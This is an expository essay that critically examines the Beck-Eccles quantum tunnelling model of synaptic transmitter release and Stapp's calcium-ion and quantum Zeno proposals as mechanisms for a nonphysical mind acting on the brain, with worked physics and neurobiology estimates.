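# Quantum synaptic release and the quantum Zeno effect as proposed ways for a mind to act on the brain

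## Why look for the mind's influence in quantum events?

Interactionist dualism is the view that the mind is not physical and that it causes physical events, such as the firing of neurons. When a person decides to raise an arm and the arm goes up, interactionists hold that the nonphysical decision affected what the brain did. Cucu (2020), in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, takes this to mean that if the mind had not acted, some physical event would have gone differently. Materialists think the decision is itself a physical event. Epiphenomenalists agree with interactionists that experience is nonphysical, but think it has no effect on the body.

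Two proposals give interactionism a physical mechanism. Friedrich Beck, a physicist, and John Eccles, a neurophysiologist, proposed that the mind acts on a quantum event that triggers the release of a chemical signal at the junctions between neurons. Henry Stapp, also a physicist, proposed that the mind uses repeated acts of observation to hold a pattern of brain activity steady through the quantum Zeno effect.

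According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), 22% of the professional philosophers who answered a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards dualism as an account of consciousness, against 51% for materialism. The 22% presumably includes some epiphenomenalists, so the share of interactionists is smaller.

### What determinism leaves for a mind to do

If the laws of physics are deterministic, the complete physical state of the world at one moment fixes its state at every later moment. The state of a person's neurons on Monday, together with everything that acts on them overnight, then determines whether their arm goes up on Tuesday, leaving nothing for a mind to determine. The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this in a 1932 address, which Information Philosopher's *Arthur Stanley Eddington* quotes at length. If physics already fixes that there will be a pipe between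 your lips on January 1, he argued, it has also fixed how your struggle on December 31 over giving up smoking will end.

An interactionist can defend the mind's influence on the brain without quantum theory. One option is to say that physical laws fail in the brain whenever a mind acts. Another is overdetermination, the idea that a physical cause and a mental cause each suffice for the same movement, but this gives the mind no power to change what happens. Critics also object that a mind pushing on matter would violate the conservation of energy. The usual reply is that conservation holds only for systems that nothing outside disturbs, and the interactionist denies that the brain is such a system. This reply is sound, but anyone who gives it must accept that the brain departs from the course that physics alone would give it, which is what many people found objectionable in the first place.

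Quantum theory seemed to offer a better way for a mind to act on the brain. On the usual reading, its laws give only probabilities for individual events, so a mind that brought about one of the possible results would not break them.

Eddington was among the first to suggest that the mind might act on the brain through quantum indeterminacy, and among the first to doubt that the indeterminacy was large enough. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), he described volition as the decision between the courses that physics leaves possible for a brain. He rejected the simplest version of the idea, in which one or a few "key-atoms" act as switches, because heat and random collisions would swamp the contribution of any single atom. He thought the mind would have to act on large groups of atoms together and "tamper with the odds on atomic behaviour". The physicist Erwin Schrödinger described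 the same problem in *Indeterminism and Free Will* (1936), where he wrote that the spread of possible outcomes is large for an atom and usually, though not necessarily, small for a large system. By 1939 Eddington had a further worry. He argued that if the behaviour of the atoms is pure chance, volition does not control it, and if it is not pure chance, the quantum limits no longer apply, because physicists calculate them by assuming chance.

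Eccles came to the question through biology. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *John Carew Eccles 1903-1997*, he chose neuroscience while still a medical student because he could find no satisfactory explanation of how mind and brain interact. By the early 1950s he was suggesting that the will acts on neurons in the cortex that are so close to firing that a minute influence can make them fire. He studied synapses, so they were the obvious place to look for such an influence.

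### From nerve impulse to chemical signal

A nerve impulse is an electrical pulse, roughly a thousandth of a second long, that travels down a neuron's output fibre. At most synapses, a narrow gap stops the impulse from passing directly into the next cell, so a chemical transmitter carries the signal across. The sending cell stores its transmitter in vesicles, tiny sacs of membrane, some of which are docked against the cell's outer membrane.

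When the impulse arrives, it opens channels that let calcium into the cell, and the calcium triggers vesicles to fuse with the membrane, as *Ca2+ channel and active zone protein abundance intersects with input-specific synapse organization* (2024) describes. The calcium binds to synaptotagmin, a vesicle protein. SNARE proteins zip together and pull the vesicle and the cell membrane into fusion. The transmitter then spills into the gap. Biologists call this fusion and release exocytosis. The transmitter drifts across the gap, binds to receptors on the receiving cell and opens ion channels there, which slightly raises or lowers that cell's voltage.

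Often, though, an impulse arrives and the synapse releases no transmitter. Physiologists therefore assign each synapse a release probability, the chance that an arriving impulse causes a vesicle to release its transmitter. Bernard Katz, who introduced the probabilistic picture, assumed many sites, each with a low and roughly equal chance of release. Later work still uses probabilities but no longer assumes they are equal. *Probabilities of evoked and spontaneous synaptic transmission at individual active zones* (2023) notes that release probabilities differ greatly from site to site and that fusion events are not wholly independent of one another. *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming* (2026) reports that the release probability of individual vesicles varies a hundredfold across synapses.

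The same paper traces the randomness to the molecular reactions by which vesicles dock, become ready to fuse and then fuse. This randomness need not be quantum. A coin toss, for example, is unpredictable because nobody tracks the coin closely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) distinguishes this sort of randomness, which reflects ignorance of the details, from the randomness of individual quantum events, which physicists have generally taken to be a basic feature of nature. Beck and Eccles need release to be random in the quantum sense, and the fact that synapses often fail does not show that it is.

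A single release also has little effect on whether the receiving cell fires. Two neurons often connect through several synapses. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* (2025) models a connection between two cortical cells with three to five synapses, each with a release probability between 0.3 and 0.5. With those figures, the chance that an impulse causes no release ranges from about 34% (three synapses at 0.3) to 3% (five at 0.5). The receiving cell also adds up inputs from many other neurons and fires only if its voltage crosses a threshold. A single excitatory input typically moves the voltage by a fraction of a millivolt, and the threshold is perhaps 10 to 20 millivolts above the resting level, so a quiet cell needs dozens of inputs or more within a few milliseconds to fire.

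A large cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. The simulated hippocampal cell in *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation and dynamic extracellular signalling* (2026) has only 316 excitatory ones, with a release probability of 0.36 in one of its settings. If an impulse reached all 316 at once and each released independently, about 114 would release on average, give or take 8 or 9. One extra release would change the total by less than 1%. That could still matter to a cell exactly at its firing threshold, but it would generally have little effect on behaviour, so a mind that worked through synapses would have to influence a great many of them together.

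### Superposition, collapse and tunnelling

Take an electron that can sit on the left or the right side of a molecule. In classical physics it is on one side or the other. In quantum theory its state can combine both:

state = a |left⟩ + b |right⟩

The brackets label the alternatives. The numbers a and b are amplitudes, and a combination of this kind is called a superposition. The Born rule gives the probability of finding the electron on the left as |a|² and on the right as |b|². If a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two contributions to the same result can cancel or reinforce each other. This effect is called interference, and ordinary ignorance about where the electron is does not produce it.

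Left undisturbed, the amplitudes change smoothly and deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation. On the textbook account, measurement replaces a superposition with one of its alternatives, so an observer who finds the electron on the left leaves it in the state |left⟩. This replacement is called collapse, and on this account it is where chance enters the theory. The mathematician John von Neumann described the smooth evolution and the collapse as two distinct processes. *Neuroscience and quantum mechanics* (Sánchez Cañizares, 2016) explains that the measurement problem is how the random, discontinuous process could arise from an interaction between two parts of the same physical world. Physicists have not agreed on an answer.

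A density matrix records the electron's state as a table. Each entry is the amplitude for its row multiplied by the amplitude for its column (strictly, by the complex conjugate of the column's amplitude, which makes no difference for real numbers like these):

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| right | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The diagonal holds the Born probabilities, and the two entries of 0.48 represent the capacity for interference. If the electron were definitely on one side, with a 36% chance that the side is the left, its table would have the same diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No amount of checking left against right can distinguish the two cases, but they can be distinguished by testing whether the electron is in the "plus" state, which has an amplitude of 1/√2 on each side. The probability of a yes is (0.6 + 0.8)²/2, or 0.98, for the superposition and 0.5 for the electron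 whose side is merely unknown.

Decoherence is the loss of this observable interference as a system becomes entangled with its surroundings, which means it is so correlated with them that it no longer has a separate state. In the table, the off-diagonal entries shrink towards zero. Decoherence does not select one of the alternatives. Much of the dispute over Stapp's proposal is about how quickly decoherence happens in warm neurons.

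Beck and Eccles's trigger relies on one more effect. A ball without the energy to get over a hill rolls back. A quantum particle in the same position has some chance of turning up on the far side, because its amplitude fades inside the barrier without dropping to zero at once. This is tunnelling. For a particle of mass m and energy E that meets a barrier of height V and width d, the chance of getting through is roughly

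T ≈ exp(−2κd), where κ = √(2m(V−E))/ħ

and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The approximation holds when the barrier is high and wide enough to make T small. Because mass and width sit inside an exponential, they matter enormously. An electron one electronvolt short of the top of a barrier half a nanometre wide gets through about 6 times in 1,000. Double the width and the figure falls to about 4 in 100,000. A proton, some 1,800 times heavier than an electron, would cross the narrower barrier with a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁵, which for any practical purpose is never.

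### Selecting an outcome or choosing a measurement

Suppose a vesicle releases its transmitter whenever the electron turns up on the left. The release probability is then 0.36, and on the collapse account nothing in the electron's prior state determines the result of a given trial. A mind might determine it. This supposed power to settle which possible result occurs is called outcome selection, and it is broadly what Beck and Eccles proposed. They say that an intention momentarily raises the probability of exocytosis. Strictly, that is a shift in the odds rather than the choice of a particular result, but it would act at the same point, where a quantum event yields one outcome or another. It also raises the question of whether a mind can shift the odds without breaking the Born rule.

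A mind might instead choose what to measure, and when, without changing the probabilities the Born rule gives for each measurement. In the electron example, suppose the "plus" test is made before checking which side the electron is on. Whether the answer is yes or no, the electron ends up with amplitudes of equal size on the two sides, so the chance of then finding it on the left is 0.5, compared with 0.36 for a direct check. Both measurements obey the Born rule, and the chance differs only because of the decision to make the extra one. Stapp's proposal works in this way. The mind rapidly repeats the same measurement on the brain, which slows the brain's drift away from the result already obtained. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on quantum approaches recounts, Stapp later also let the observer's values bias which outcomes occur, but the Zeno argument does not depend on that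 addition.

Sánchez Cañizares points out that quantum mechanics does not determine which measurement takes place, and that physicists in practice treat the choice as a free variable for the observer to set. This might seem to leave the choice to a mind. But using the choice as an input to an equation does not rule out a physical cause for it, just as using a gun's aim as an input to a ballistics calculation does not rule out a physical cause for the aim.

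Both proposals also assume that collapse is real and that nothing physical fixes its result in advance. Several respectable interpretations of quantum mechanics deny this. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. In the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse, and every outcome occurs in some branch of the world. Neither leaves an open result for a mind to select, and Cucu, who is sympathetic to dualism, concludes that interpretations without collapse do not help the interactionist. Accepting collapse does not require giving minds a role. In the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, collapses occur at random, with no observer involved.

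Beck and Eccles could perhaps accept collapses of that kind, since they need only an event whose outcome is open. Stapp needs much more, namely an observer whose choices lie outside the physical description and take effect inside the brain. He builds on von Neumann's finding that the predictions are the same wherever one draws the line between the observed system and the observer, and he draws it within the observer's own brain. Von Neumann's result permits this, but it also means that the success of the predictions is no evidence that a nonphysical mind lies on the far side of the line.

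## How did Beck and Eccles connect intention to transmitter release?

Over several decades Eccles narrowed down where he thought the mind acts on the brain. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), written with the philosopher Karl Popper, he proposed that the two interact in whole areas of cortex. In 1982 he still thought the mind acted on a large system of interacting neurons. In 1986 he proposed instead that it acts on single synapses, by altering the probability that they release transmitter. In his lecture *The Effect of Silent Thinking on the Cerebral Cortex*, which presents this version at length, he dismisses the earlier ideas, including his own, as "nebular".

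Eccles owed much of the new idea to the physicist Henry Margenau, whose book *The Miracle of Existence* (1984) compared the mind to the probability field of a quantum system, which carries neither energy nor matter. Margenau supposed that several changes are always possible in the brain, each with its own probability, and that the body supplies the energy for whichever one occurs. The mind would affect only which change that is. Eccles therefore looked for a place where a change of probability would be enough to influence a neuron, and a synapse that releases transmitter on half of its impulses or fewer was an obvious candidate. Blood-flow studies of the time, in which silent thinking raised activity in particular areas of cortex, persuaded him that the mind did have such an influence.

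Eccles thought this also answered the objection from conservation of energy. Moving a bit of membrane takes very little energy, and he suggested that the escaping transmitter could provide it. This answer is less secure than he supposed because, as Cucu points out, when a system in a superposition of two energies collapses onto one of them, its energy generally differs from its previous average.

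### The vesicular grid and the uncertainty principle

A bouton is the swollen end of a nerve fibre, where it meets the next cell. It holds thousands of vesicles, but only a few dozen sit against the membrane facing the gap between the two cells. In the 1970s Akert and his colleagues froze synapses, split them open and found these vesicles in a regular hexagonal pattern, packed between dense projections from the membrane. Eccles called this structure the presynaptic vesicular grid. By his account, each bouton in the brain has one grid, which usually holds 30 to 50 vesicles, and each vesicle contains 5,000 to 10,000 transmitter molecules.

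It interested Eccles that an impulse releases at most one vesicle from the grid, and often none. If a grid had 40 vesicles that acted independently, and an impulse had a 30% chance of releasing at least one, then about one in six of the impulses that released any vesicles would release two or more. A strict limit of one implies that the vesicles do not act independently, and Eccles inferred that some organisation of the grid controls release as a whole. This later allowed him and Beck to treat an entire grid as a single device with two possible results.

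Could quantum uncertainty affect something as big as a vesicle? Eccles took his test from Margenau. In the form he used it, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle relates the uncertainty in an object's position, Δx, to the uncertainty in its velocity, Δv:

Δx Δv ≥ ħ/m

The exact lower limit is half of this. A vesicle 40 nanometres across has a mass m of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams. If its position is uncertain by 1 nanometre, its velocity is uncertain by only a third of a nanometre per tenth of a millisecond, which is too little to matter. But a vesicle in the grid is already in place, so Eccles argued that only a small patch of membrane has to move. He considered a patch measuring 10 nanometres in each direction, with a mass of about 10⁻¹⁸ grams. For the same uncertainty in position, the uncertainty in the patch's velocity amounts to about 10 nanometres in a tenth of a millisecond, roughly the movement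 needed to open the vesicle. He concluded that a mental intention could conceivably alter the chance of release.

This calculation ignores heat. At 300 kelvin, close to body temperature, random thermal motion gives an object of that mass a typical velocity of about 2 metres per second in any one direction. The quantum uncertainty in its velocity is only about 0.0001 metres per second, some 20,000 times smaller. Eccles had shown that this uncertainty was large enough to move the membrane, but thermal motion would swamp it, much as Eddington feared for his key-atoms. When Beck estimated how light an object must be for quantum effects to outweigh thermal ones, he got about 10⁻²³ grams, a hundred-thousandth of the mass of the patch. Their joint work moved the quantum event from the vesicle or membrane to something far lighter, whose movement triggers the release.

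### Dendrons and psychons

Eccles acknowledged that a single release has a negligible effect on the brain, and supposed that an intention acts on many synapses together. He listed several sources of amplification. A large pyramidal neuron in the cortex has about 10,000 synapses on the small spines of its branches, an intention would reach many such neurons with similar functions, and those neurons would excite others nearby.

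Rough figures show what the first two would achieve. Suppose 1,000 of a neuron's synapses receive an impulse within the time over which the cell adds up its inputs, and each has a release probability of 0.3. On average 300 will release, give or take 14. If the mind raises the probability to 0.35, the average becomes 350, well outside the normal variation. Across 100 such neurons, a rise of one percentage point would add 1,000 releases to an average of 30,000, while chance alone would vary the total by about 145. So a slight influence on each synapse would be enough, provided the mind shifted all the probabilities in the same direction.

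In 1986 Eccles said only that an intention reaches the right synapses by spreading over neurons with similar functions. He gave a more definite answer in a 1990 paper in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*, and developed it in his book *How the Self Controls Its Brain* (1994). Pyramidal neurons send a long branch, the apical dendrite, up towards the surface of the cortex, and the branches of neighbouring cells run together in bundles. Eccles called each bundle a dendron. He estimated that a dendron contains the apical dendrites of very roughly 100 cells and that the human cortex has about 40 million dendrons. He proposed that the mind also comes in units, which he named psychons. In his proposal, each psychon is an elementary experience with its own dendron, and the two can affect each other.

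Dendrons have some basis in anatomy, since the bundles exist, but that does not make them functional units. Psychons have no comparable support. Eccles introduced them to match the dendrons, and nobody can count the units of an experience to check whether there are 40 million. The pairing gives the mind definite targets but does not explain why a given psychon goes with a given dendron. It also makes it harder to understand how millions of separate units form one person with one intention. An interactionist who starts with a single undivided mind does not have this problem.

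The proposal also limits the mind to changing the probability that a synapse releases transmitter when an impulse arrives. An intention cannot make a silent synapse release transmitter, so a psychon can only modulate activity already passing through its dendron. Eccles therefore predicted that if the background firing in the cortex stopped, the mind could no longer act on the brain and the person would lose consciousness. He cited the coma that follows when a midbrain injury shuts down the reticular activating system, which keeps the cortex active. This is weak support, because a materialist who thinks consciousness is cortical activity would predict the same thing.

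### The 1992 tunnelling model

Beck and Eccles published their model in 1992 in *Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness*. In their model, an impulse reaches a bouton and puts the grid into a short-lived metastable state. An energy barrier separates this state from the one that leads to release. If the system gets through the barrier before the metastable state decays, a vesicle opens; otherwise, the impulse causes no release.

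Beck described this with a single number, q, which measures how far the trigger has moved, and an imaginary particle of mass M that moves along q. Physicists call such a thing a quasi-particle. It stands for the combined motion of however many atoms or electrons are really involved, and it obeys the same equation as an ordinary particle:

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2M) ∂²ψ/∂q² + V(q)ψ

Here ψ is the amplitude for finding the quasi-particle at each value of q, and V(q) is the energy barrier. The first term on the right represents the energy of motion. When the impulse arrives, ψ lies entirely on the near side of the barrier. Part of it then tunnels through. By the time the metastable state decays, the grid is in a superposition:

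state = √(1 − p) |no release⟩ + √p |release⟩

Collapse turns this superposition into either release or no release, with probability p for release. In this model, a release probability of 0.3 means that 30% of the squared amplitude has passed through the barrier.

Georgiev, in *The causal consciousness*, gives the formula for the rate k at which the quasi-particle gets through:

k ≈ ω₀ exp(−(2/ħ) ∫ √(2M[V(q) − E₀]) dq), where ω₀ = E₀/ħ

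E₀ is the energy of the quasi-particle in its metastable state, and the integral runs from one side of the barrier to the other. The exponential is the tunnelling formula from the last section, extended to barriers whose height varies. One can think of ω₀ as the number of attempts per second and the exponential as the chance that each one succeeds. If the metastable state lasts for a time τ, then p = 1 − exp(−kτ).

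Suppose, for illustration, that E₀ is about 0.013 electronvolts and τ is a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. The quasi-particle then makes about 20 attempts to get through the barrier. For a release probability of 0.3, each attempt must have a 1.8% chance of success. Raising the release probability to 0.4 requires a 2.6% chance per attempt, which would happen if the gap between E₀ and the top of the barrier shrank by about a sixth.

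The alternative to tunnelling is for heat to give the trigger enough energy to get over the barrier. By Arrhenius's law, the rate is then proportional to exp(−E_A/k_BT), where E_A is the height of the barrier, T the temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant. Georgiev says that Beck and Eccles chose tunnelling because thermal activation is largely uncontrolled and depends mainly on the temperature of the surroundings, whereas a small change in E₀ or in the barrier can finely adjust the tunnelling rate. This is a reason to want the trigger to work by tunnelling, not evidence that it does. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) argues that a quantum description of release in these synapses involves tunnelling because the probability of release is below one. But a trigger that relied on heat could fail just as often.

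### Where the intention comes in

The equations contain a mass, a barrier, an energy and a time, but no term for an intention. Beck and Eccles put the mind's influence at the collapse. Lowering the barrier, as in the example above, would require a physical force, which they wanted to avoid. Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles’s Quantum Processes in the Synapse* quotes their 1992 paper as placing the momentary rise in release probability in "selected cortical areas". They called the process quantal selection. Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, likewise tied conscious action to the reduction, or collapse, of the quantum state.

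Beck and Eccles make two separate claims, and the mathematics supports only the first. The first is that a tunnelling event decides whether a vesicle opens, which is a hypothesis about synapses that a materialist could accept. The second is that an intention shifts the result of the event away from what the physical state alone would give. If p is 0.3 according to the Schrödinger equation and the barrier has not changed, the Born rule implies that 30% of such impulses will cause a release. A mind that makes it 35% has changed the frequency without changing anything the frequency is supposed to depend on, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the mind breaks no physical law.

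In their 1992 paper, Beck and Eccles explicitly say that the probability of release goes up. The amplification depends on this increase, because a neuron fires more when it receives more transmitter than it otherwise would. One could try to avoid the problem by saying that the mind picks individual results while keeping the overall frequency at 30%, for instance by moving releases from one moment to another, but that would be a different proposal.

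### How light must the trigger be?

Beck and Eccles needed to show that quantum effects could outweigh thermal ones in a warm brain. They compared two energies. Johnstone and Alegaonkar (2023), in *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness*, set out the calculation. The thermal energy of motion along one direction is ½k_BT. The zero-point energy is the energy that a confined particle has even at absolute zero, because confining it to a region of width Δq makes its momentum uncertain by some amount Δp:

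E₀ = (Δp)²/2M

A lighter particle has more zero-point energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the critical mass, below which the zero-point energy is the larger:

M_c = (Δp)²/k_BT

Beck and Eccles took T as 300 kelvin and Δq as 1 ångström, about the size of an atom. They obtained roughly 10⁻²³ grams, or six times the mass of a hydrogen atom.

The figure of six hydrogen masses comes from setting Δp to h/Δq, where h is Planck's constant (2πħ). Then Δp is 6.6 × 10⁻²⁴ kilogram-metres per second, k_BT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and M_c is 1.06 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, or 6.3 hydrogen masses. But the uncertainty principle requires only that Δp be at least ħ/(2Δq), which is 4π times smaller. Because the formula squares Δp, using this minimum divides the critical mass by (4π)², or about 158, to give 0.04 hydrogen masses, about 74 times the mass of an electron.

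This considerably affects what the quasi-particle could be. The candidates below include the Davydov soliton, a travelling vibration in a protein. Georgiev and James Glazebrook later proposed it as the trigger in the SNARE proteins. Johnstone and Alegaonkar give the soliton's effective mass as about 5% of hydrogen's.

| Candidate | Mass (hydrogen = 1) | Below 6.3? | Below 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|
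| Electron | 0.0005 | yes | yes |
| Davydov soliton | 0.05 | yes | no, narrowly |
| Hydrogen atom | 1 | yes | no |
| Carbon atom | 12 | no | no |
| Eccles's membrane patch | 600,000 | no | no |

Neither version is exactly right. In the minimum formula, Δq is a standard deviation, which is much smaller than 1 ångström for a particle confined to a region 1 ångström wide. For a particle in a box of that width with hard walls, the zero-point energy gives a critical mass of 1.6 hydrogen masses, so hydrogen would just qualify. The estimate rules out vesicles and patches of membrane, and electrons clearly qualify at this distance, but it is too rough to decide whether hydrogen does. This matters because hydrogen is the lightest atom that a protein could move.

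A particle can pass the test and still hop over a barrier more often than it tunnels through, because the critical mass takes no account of the barrier. By the tunnelling formula, a hydrogen atom would get through a barrier 1 ångström wide, with its top 0.1 electronvolts above the atom's energy, on about one attempt in a million. At 300 kelvin, the thermal factor for getting over the same barrier is about one in 50. Hydrogen is well below the limit of six, yet heat would carry it across some 20,000 times as often as tunnelling. A much higher barrier would favour tunnelling, but then the atom would hardly ever cross by either route.

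### Electron transfer and its time scale

In 1996 Beck turned to electron transfer as the trigger for transmitter release. In electron transfer, an electron passes from one part of a molecule, the donor, to another, the acceptor, or between neighbouring molecules. Georgiev recounts that a further study of the energies had shown that tunnelling survives thermal interference only if it is a transition within a molecule, and that a quantum movement of the whole release machinery would not. He compares the resulting movement of charge across a membrane to what happens at a junction between two types of semiconductor. Beck and Eccles adopted this version in their 1998 paper, published the year after Eccles died, and Beck was still arguing for tunnelling at synapses in 2008.

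This is the most plausible form of the proposal. Electrons certainly tunnel in living cells, and photosynthesis and respiration depend on it. They often tunnel a nanometre or more, at least ten times the distance Beck and Eccles assumed in 1992. At 1 nanometre the critical mass is a hundred times lower than at their distance. With the minimum uncertainty it is about 0.7 electron masses, which would rule out electron tunnelling. Since electrons tunnel that far at ordinary temperatures, the critical mass is evidently a poor guide to where tunnelling occurs.

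Electron transfer also weakens the contrast between tunnelling and thermal activation. The 1992 model implied that temperature should not affect the trigger. Johnstone and Alegaonkar regard this as disproved, because cooling to 4 °C stops the vesicle fusion that neuronal proteins drive in the test tube. But tunnelling in a protein often depends on temperature, since the surrounding atoms must first move into a suitable arrangement. Georgiev cites the enzyme methylamine dehydrogenase, which moves a proton by tunnelling at a rate that varies strongly with temperature. Sensitivity to temperature therefore does not rule out a tunnelling trigger, though it does mean that the rate depends on the random thermal motion that Beck and Eccles had hoped to exclude.

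The electron version lacks a connection to release. The known sequence runs from calcium binding to the zipping of the SNARE proteins and includes no electron transfer. Beck would need to identify an electron donor and acceptor at the synapse, and to show that vesicles stay closed when the electron does not move.

Beck's time scale creates a further difficulty for the role of intention. He placed cellular processes between milliseconds and nanoseconds, and quantum processes between picoseconds and femtoseconds (thousandths of a picosecond). The boundary follows from the same comparison of energies as before. A quantum oscillation whose energy ħω equals ½k_BT at 300 kelvin takes about 0.3 picoseconds per cycle, and faster oscillations have more energy. Beck regarded the gap between the two ranges as an advantage because he could treat the quantum event at each synapse separately from the slow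 activity of the surrounding network.

An intention, however, is a slow process. Deciding to raise an arm takes a good fraction of a second. A synapse that receives ten impulses a second, each opening the trigger for a picosecond, is open to influence for about a hundred-billionth of the time, and the thousands of other synapses on the same neuron open at different moments. If the mind has to act while the trigger is open, it must either keep track of all these moments or apply a steady bias that takes effect whenever an impulse arrives. The steady bias is a much simpler assumption, and it fits Eccles's picture of a field spread over a dendron. It would also mean that, while the intention lasted, every active synapse in the dendron would release transmitter more often than its physical state predicts.

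## Does the real machinery of release leave room for a quantum trigger?

When Beck and Eccles published their model in 1992, nobody had shown which proteins make a vesicle fuse with the cell membrane. Biologists have since identified most of them and worked out roughly the order in which they act. A quantum trigger would now have to act at a specific step in that sequence, one that something with very little mass can affect and that determines whether the vesicle opens.

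### From calcium channel to fusion pore

A calcium channel is a protein with a pore that lets calcium ions cross the membrane. *Synapses, Quantum Theory and Panpsychism* (Smith, 2008) describes it by comparison with potassium channels, whose structures were already known from X-ray crystallography. In the first potassium channel solved this way, the narrowest stretch of the pore is 1.2 nanometres long and about 0.3 nanometres wide. When an impulse changes the voltage across the membrane, paddle-shaped parts of the protein move and the pore opens. Calcium ions then pass two binding sites in turn. Each ion that reaches the outer site repels the ion at the inner site, which then enters the cell.

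The channels cluster around the docked vesicles, so calcium briefly reaches a high concentration in a region about 200 nanometres across, which physiologists call a microdomain. Smith gives the concentration as 10 to 25 micromolar for about 300 microseconds. A sphere of that size holds 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ litres, so at those concentrations it contains only 25 to 63 free calcium ions, and Smith's figure of billions is a mistake.

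These ions bind to synaptotagmin, the calcium sensor. Each vesicle exposes about fifteen synaptotagmin molecules to the microdomain, and each molecule binds four or five ions. Filling them all would take 60 to 75 ions, more than the microdomain usually contains at any moment, though new ones keep arriving while the channels are open.

Until calcium arrives, synaptotagmin and another protein, complexin, hold the SNARE proteins partly zipped. Biologists call a vesicle in this state primed. Neuroscience News' *3-D Protein Structure Offers Insight into Rapid Communication by Brain Cells* describes 2017 crystal structures of the primed complex, in which two synaptotagmin molecules bind the SNAREs from opposite sides. Mutations that disrupt either attachment severely impair release in living neurons. When calcium binds, the complex unlocks, the SNAREs zip up fully and the membranes fuse.

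Fusion takes a lot of energy because two strongly cohesive membranes have to break and merge. The barrier is typically 25 to 30 times the thermal energy k_BT, over a movement of a couple of nanometres. If the membranes made a billion attempts a second to cross it, they would fuse about once a minute with a barrier of 25 k_BT and about once every three hours with one of 30 k_BT. To fuse within a millisecond at the same attempt rate, they would need a barrier of about 14 k_BT, so the SNAREs have to remove around half of the original barrier.

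A lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings described how SNARE complexes release a vesicle's contents so quickly. Six of them form an inner ring around the point of contact and carry out the fusion, which on its own releases the contents over about a second. A second ring of six pulls on the surrounding membrane, raising the pressure inside the vesicle to about 3 atmospheres, and release then takes less than a millisecond. Signals such as serotonin and dopamine can switch a vesicle from twelve working SNAREs to six, so the brain has its own physical way to adjust release. The transmitter escapes through a fusion pore 1 to 2 nanometres wide.

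The membrane is far too heavy to tunnel through this barrier. For Eccles's patch, the probability would be about exp(−550,000), so any quantum trigger must act at an earlier step.

### Does any single event decide the outcome?

Smith argued in 2008 that it is hard to see where a quantum fluctuation could significantly change the probability of release. Several calcium ions must bind to each of many sensors, which then act together with a complex of other proteins.

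This is a serious problem for Beck and Eccles's treatment of the grid as a single device. Eccles had inferred that the grid acts as a unit because an impulse releases at most one of its 30 to 50 vesicles. In *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*, Georgiev (2021) cites a simpler explanation, that a cortical synapse appears to have only one functional release site at a time. Synapses in the sensory and motor pathways, by contrast, reliably release several vesicles per impulse. If a single site explains the limit in the cortex, the vesicles need not share a quantum state. Beck and Eccles's metastable state has a modern counterpart in the primed vesicle, which a clamp holds back from fusing. But calcium removes the clamp, and biologists can explain this without a tunnelling electron.

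Smith's argument gives weaker support to the claim that individual particles make no difference. Release requires several calcium ions to bind together, so its rate rises with roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration. An increase from 25 ions to 26 multiplies the rate by (26/25)⁴, or 1.17, which raises a release probability of 0.30 to 0.34. If there are 63 ions to begin with, one more raises the same probability only to about 0.32. A single ion is therefore not negligible, even though these figures assume that the extra ion stays in the microdomain throughout and ignore the greater influence of ions close to the vesicle.

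No single ion determines release either. Chance alone would make the number of ions vary by 5 to 8, so a mind controlling release through calcium would have to steer several ions at every synapse it used, whereas Beck and Eccles had hoped for one event per synapse. Smith also asked how the will would find the right synapses among at least a hundred billion, no two of which are alike. Eccles's dendrons would narrow the search, but a psychon would still have to deal with sensors and channels that differ between synapses.

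### Stapp's spreading calcium ion

Stapp located a quantum effect in the calcium ion's journey from the channel to the sensor. *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology* (Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard, 2005) starts from the width of the channel, which is less than a nanometre at its narrowest point. Passing through it tightly confines the ion's sideways position, so by the uncertainty principle its sideways velocity becomes uncertain. The ion's wave packet, the region over which its amplitude is spread, therefore fans out as it leaves the channel. When it reaches the small site that triggers release, part of the packet hits the site and part misses. The vesicle then enters a superposition of release and no release, and the same happens at trillions of other nerve terminals.

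Smith reports Stapp's estimate that, for a pore 1 nanometre wide, the uncertainty in a calcium ion's sideways velocity is about 1% of its forward velocity. This is about right. The ion has a mass of 6.6 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so the sideways uncertainty, ħ/(mΔx), is 1.6 metres per second. Its typical velocity in any one direction at body temperature is about 250 metres per second, so the ratio is about 0.6%. Smith objects that the channel opens to considerably more than 2 nanometres at one end. But the narrowest part matters most, and if that is 0.3 nanometres wide, as in the potassium channel, the ratio rises to about 2%.

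After the ion leaves the pore, it constantly collides with water molecules. These collisions completely randomise its direction within about 10 femtoseconds, in which time it moves less than a hundredth of a nanometre. It then wanders at random for something like a microsecond before it meets a sensor, if it ever does. If it instead flew straight for 50 nanometres, an uncertainty of 1% would spread it sideways by half a nanometre, a little over twice its diameter. The collisions are enough to explain why some ions miss, and the narrowness of the pore has no noticeable effect on the result.

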